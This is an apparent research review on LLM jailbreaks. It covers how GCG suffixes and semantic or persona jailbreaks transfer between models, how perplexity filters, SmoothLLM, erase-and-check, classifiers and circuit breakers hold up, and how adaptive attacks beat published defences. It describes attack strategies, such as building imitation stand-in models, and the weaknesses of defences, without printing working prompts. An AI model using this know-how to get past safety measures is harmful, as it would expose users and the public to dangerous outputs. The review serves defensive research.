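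This result uses an unusual measure of transfer: the probability that a jailbreak that worked on the target model was stronger on the source model than one that failed on the target. Two models can therefore score highly because the same few jailbreaks work on both, even if nearly all the others fail.

In a second experiment, which measured success more directly, Angell and colleagues trained three source models to imitate a target's replies to harmless requests while keeping their own refusals of harmful ones. Training Qwen-2.5-14B to imitate Gemma-2-27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Strong jailbreaks then transferred better in all three cases, as did GCG suffixes made on the altered models. This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer. It also means an attacker could make a more useful stand-in for a closed model without sending that model any harmful requests.

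Resistance to a jailbreak can also carry over between models. According to Angell's talk, Qwen-2.5-7B was highly vulnerable to a well-known role-play prompt called AIM, but it began to refuse the prompt after imitating Llama-3.1-8B, which usually refuses it.

For GCG, similarity between models seems to predict transfer well only within a model family. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared the success of transferred suffixes with a different measure of similarity. Among models of the same family, the rank correlation was +0.91, so suffixes tended to transfer more successfully between more similar models. Across families it was −0.34, and the correlations for three other measures of similarity also changed sign. The target's resistance may matter more than similarity when the models come from different developers. On undefended Mistral-7B, 36% of the transferred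 suffixes worked on one set of requests and 11.8% on a second set.

### Do semantic jailbreaks transfer better?

Semantic jailbreaks have transferred better than token-level ones in particular comparisons, but the evidence doesn't support that claim for semantic jailbreaks as a class. Angell and colleagues' 2025 paper can't settle the question because its main results pool all 33 strategies, including PAIR, persuasion, encodings and ready-made GCG suffixes. The later version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), compares types and reports that persona-style jailbreaks transfer far more often than ciphers.

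That finding compares prose with encodings, which are not token-level jailbreaks and can fail simply because a model can't decode them. In the talk, Angell says that GCG suffixes no longer work well on most models and that having another model rewrite the prompt, as in PAIR, is probably the most successful approach. Both claims are about how often attacks succeed, not whether a successful attack transfers to another model.

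A semantic jailbreak can also be specific to certain models. AIM worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models and poorly on the rest. Other persona prompts have transferred better. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), prompts developed on GPT-4o-mini cut refusals by 70% on GPT-4o and 50% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with the same attacks without a persona. However, fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers.

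GCG suffixes may transfer less well because the search can fit them too closely to one model. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) calls such sequences "overfitted" and proposes a method that avoids them. But semantic and token-level jailbreaks both have some chance of transferring, because they are text and every model can receive text. By contrast, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks applied directly to a language model's internal representations jailbroke that model but failed on others.

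## Which attacks can be detected, and which defences stop them?

Many defences inspect or alter a prompt before the model answers it. Researchers designed most of them to counter GCG, so they rely on features of its suffixes: the text is improbable, it sits in one place, and small changes stop it from working. Semantic jailbreaks usually have none of these features.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. For a prompt of n tokens, where each p is the probability that the reference model gives a token after reading the tokens before it:

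perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ))

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If each token had a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 1,000.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Pratap and colleagues report that Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged their method fails on jailbreaks people write by hand.

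A lower perplexity threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, tested a filter with a threshold of 175.6. It accepted 88% of harmless prompts, compared with 98% for the classifier Llama Guard 2. Refusing about one ordinary request in eight would be a serious drawback for a public chatbot. Alon and Kamfonas tried to reduce such errors by adding a second classifier that uses both a prompt's length and its perplexity.

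### Noise, deletion and rewording

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. It then follows the majority of the replies. The method assumes that a few changed characters are enough to break the attack. If α is the probability that the changes break the jailbreak in one copy, the probability of stopping it with N copies is:

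P = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the defence succeeds about 95% of the time if α is 0.7, but only about 0.2% of the time if α is 0.1. Voting therefore helps a lot against fragile attacks but hardly at all against robust ones. In its published tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% by changing 10% of the characters. However, the model must generate a full reply for every copy, and its answers to harmless requests get somewhat worse.

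Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt, one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. In the detective-novel example, deleting the twenty junk tokens leaves a plain request for the ending, which the filter should recognise. The method is therefore mathematically guaranteed to detect harmful prompts with a suffix at least as well as the filter detects them without one, provided the suffix is no longer than the maximum deletion. The guarantee doesn't cover the user who poses as a proofreader, because no deletion from the end turns that message into a plain request.

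Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt in several ways, such as by paraphrasing, summarising or translating it, and takes a vote over the replies. It relies on rewording to destroy an attack while preserving a harmless request. A GCG suffix is unlikely to survive a paraphrase, but a role-play may well survive because a faithful paraphrase keeps the persona and the request. The method's published results were nevertheless strong against both PAIR and GCG.

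### GCG and PAIR against two of these defences

Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM on both attacks. They set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in their benchmark, so that it would block none of the plain requests. They used GCG suffixes generated on Vicuna for the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
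|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR | None | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 3% | 17% | 40% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |

The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM each stopped nearly all of the GCG attacks. On Vicuna, the perplexity filter barely affected PAIR, but SmoothLLM more than halved its success rate. SmoothLLM's character noise can therefore weaken semantic prompts even when their meaning is still clear. This may be because PAIR stops at its first success, so some of its prompts may only just work, and a small disturbance could make the model refuse.

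On GPT-3.5, the perplexity filter cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 17%, which is harder to explain because PAIR writes prose. The filter examines only the prompt, so the prompts that jailbroke GPT-3.5 probably contained more unusual text than those that jailbroke Vicuna. PAIR's prompts evidently aren't always as fluent as ordinary writing.

These tests were static. Chao and colleagues found each jailbreak on an undefended model and then sent it to a defended one. PAIR's attacker model could not revise a prompt that the defence had stopped, and GCG could not adapt either, though a suffix search can also optimise for low perplexity.

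### Public semantic prompts against six defences

Pratap and colleagues tested whether the assumptions behind these defences hold for semantic jailbreaks. They took 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They tested the four defences above and two others. One, self-denoised smoothing, hides 30% of the tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps and takes a vote over seven versions. The other monitors whole conversations.

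The table gives success rates for the five defences tested on single prompts. The last column gives the highest rate among Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo-3.1 and Qwen 3.6.

| Defence | Mean of six models | Granite 4.1 | Phi-4 | Highest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 56% | 24% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 49% | 38% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 43% | 20% | 11% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 28% | 36% | 0% |
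| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 62.5% | 32% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 52% | 11% | 5% |

No defence gave consistent protection. Erase-and-check had the same average success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, which fits the idea that the attack doesn't depend on any removable part. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, but these cover only 100 prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds, so they are much weaker evidence than 3,000 separate prompts would be.

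The averages are a poor measure of how much a defence can help, because four of the six models refused every prompt without one. A defence could improve the results only for Granite and Phi-4. The prompts were already public, so some developers may have trained their models to refuse them.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe. Their main example is Phi-4, where the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. They suggest that character noise disturbs the surface features that the model relies on to refuse. This explanation is possible, but the evidence for the increase is weak because the p-value is about 0.03 and they made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons.

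Changes of similar size appeared under the perplexity detector, even though it never flagged a prompt. Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11%, perhaps partly because a separate heuristic filtered out 803 of the 3,000 records. Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5%, which filtering can't explain because it can only block prompts. Differences between runs or errors by the judge are more likely causes, and they could also account for much of the change under SmoothLLM. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% under self-denoised smoothing is too large to dismiss this way, but Phi-4's rate rose under the same defence.

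The audit therefore shows only that these defences did not reliably stop public semantic prompts on the two models vulnerable to those prompts. This doesn't contradict Chao and colleagues' finding that SmoothLLM weakened PAIR on Vicuna, because the audit used different prompts and models.

### Harm spread over a conversation

Pratap and colleagues tested a conversation monitor against attacks that split a harmful goal across four innocent-looking turns. The monitor scores the conversation after every turn and adds up the evidence, so the total should cross a threshold if the later turns look more harmful. Of 6,000 conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of those.

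Pratap and colleagues ran no test without the monitor, so the 42.1% doesn't directly show how much the monitor helped, but it can't have helped much. The monitor also raised 523 alarms in conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. Even if every one of these had prevented a jailbreak, the rate without the monitor would have been only about 51%. They count the 523 as false alarms, but some may have been correct warnings about attacks that failed.

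The researchers chose the monitor's stopping rule themselves, and half of the conversations used a simple keyword scorer. In its original evaluation, the monitoring method had a reported success rate of 93% on its own benchmark. The poor result could be due to this version of the method, harder attacks, or both.

### Training the model and classifying content

Safety training made more difference than any of the five single-prompt defences in the audit. A model that refused all the prompts without a defence was safer than Granite or Phi-4 with any defence. But refusing single prompts did not guarantee resistance over a conversation. The attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% on single prompts to 75.7% in the multi-turn test, while the rate for OLMo-3.1 reached only 5%.

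Circuit breakers also change the model, modifying its internal representations so that it stops when it begins to produce harmful content. The defence does not depend on what the prompt looks like, so in principle it could block both suffix attacks and role-play attacks.

Classifiers such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) check the content of the prompt, the reply or both, without changing the model. Checking the prompt alone takes little compute but can miss harm that becomes obvious only in the reply. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of AutoDAN prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B when given only the prompt.

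A check on the reply has more information to use than a check on the prompt, but it has to wait for the model to write something. Cai and colleagues measured how long each kind of check took to reject a jailbreak on a single graphics processor. Checking the prompt took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Checking the full reply took up to 8.8 seconds with Phi-3 and more than 334 seconds with Qwen1.5-72B. A commercial service would have faster hardware, but it would still pay to generate replies that it never shows to the user.

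Cai and colleagues proposed a compromise that relies on transfer, since a jailbreak made for a large model may also work on a very small one. Their system has a small model write 20 draft replies before the large model sees the prompt. Llama Guard 2 checks the drafts, and the system blocks the prompt if Llama Guard 2 flags more than 15% as unsafe. The check took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and the system accepted 98% of harmless prompts.

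With one of the small models, the drafts reduced missed GCG attacks by an average of 57% compared with checking only the prompt. For AutoDAN, which can produce more fluent text, the reduction was only 7.7%. The target models were also old, and it isn't clear that a model with 125 million parameters could follow the long role-plays that current models can.

### Attackers who know about the defence

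A static test shows whether a defence stops attacks that its designers could already have seen. In an adaptive attack, the attacker generally tries a prompt, measures how close it came to beating the complete system, and uses the result to choose the next prompt.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers found their attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a model suggested changes, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

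Only two of the 12 defences were tested against jailbreaks. One, circuit breakers, failed in 100% of cases. The other, RPO, adds an optimised protective text to the prompt. It failed in 98% of cases against a reinforcement-learning attack and 96% against a gradient attack. The other ten defences were tested against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Four of these ten were content detectors. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

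The detector results are weaker evidence about jailbreak classifiers. Three of the four detectors were small classifiers that checked text for injected instructions, and the automated attacker could see each detector's confidence score, which a commercial provider would normally hide. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

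The researchers found gradient methods unreliable despite the result against RPO, and they generally recommend attacks that work directly in text. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. Many of the strongest adaptive attacks don't need strange text, so a filter for it won't stop them.

### How well models resist in late 2026

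Recent measurements test complete systems and show large differences between models, but mostly don't separate semantic from token-level attacks. The research organisation FAR.AI tried to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) for each of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost below $14,000.

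The accompanying methodology, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that breaking the two weaker models costs about $58 and $278. It also says that passing the test "does not guarantee security", because the test uses a sample of common attacks. An attacker with a new method might pay much less than $14,000.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The attacks include single prompts and conversations.

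| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons requests | Biological weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attack that rarely works on one attempt can still succeed if repeated many times. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% success rate would give an attacker about even odds of at least one success in 50 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests are harder than others. Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November, in which the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan takes attacks for its tests from such contests, so its figures probably reflect mostly human-written prompts.

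Multi-turn attacks remain a weakness even for models that resist single prompts well. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares 15 somewhat older models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with single prompts and 11.16% over several turns, and for GPT-5.4 the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. However, all three Amazon Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The multi-turn attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

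A model could score perfectly on any of these tests by refusing everything, so the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker could. Differences between the two groups may therefore come from the surrounding software as well as the models' training.

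| Defence | Assumption | Evidence on token-level attacks | Evidence on semantic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The attack is improbable text | GCG on Vicuna fell from 56% to 3% | PAIR on Vicuna fell from 88% to 81%; the detector never fired on public prompts |
| SmoothLLM | Changing a few characters breaks the attack | GCG on Vicuna fell from 56% to 5% | PAIR on Vicuna fell from 88% to 39%; no consistent benefit on public prompts |
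| Erase-and-check | Deleting a short span exposes the request | Certified accuracy of 92% and 99% with two filters | Deleting more text made no difference |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack | Strong published results on GCG | Strong published results on PAIR; no benefit on public prompts |
| Safety training | Refusals extend to new attacks | GCG reached only 2% on undefended Llama-2 | Four of six models refused all public prompts, but multi-turn attacks reached 5% to 76% |
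| Circuit breakers | The model can interrupt harmful output however it was prompted | No separate figure in the adaptive test | Nasr and colleagues' text-based attack succeeded in 100% of cases |
| Content classifiers | Harm is recognisable in the prompt or reply | Draft replies cut missed GCG attacks by 57% | Little gain on AutoDAN, which can be fluent |
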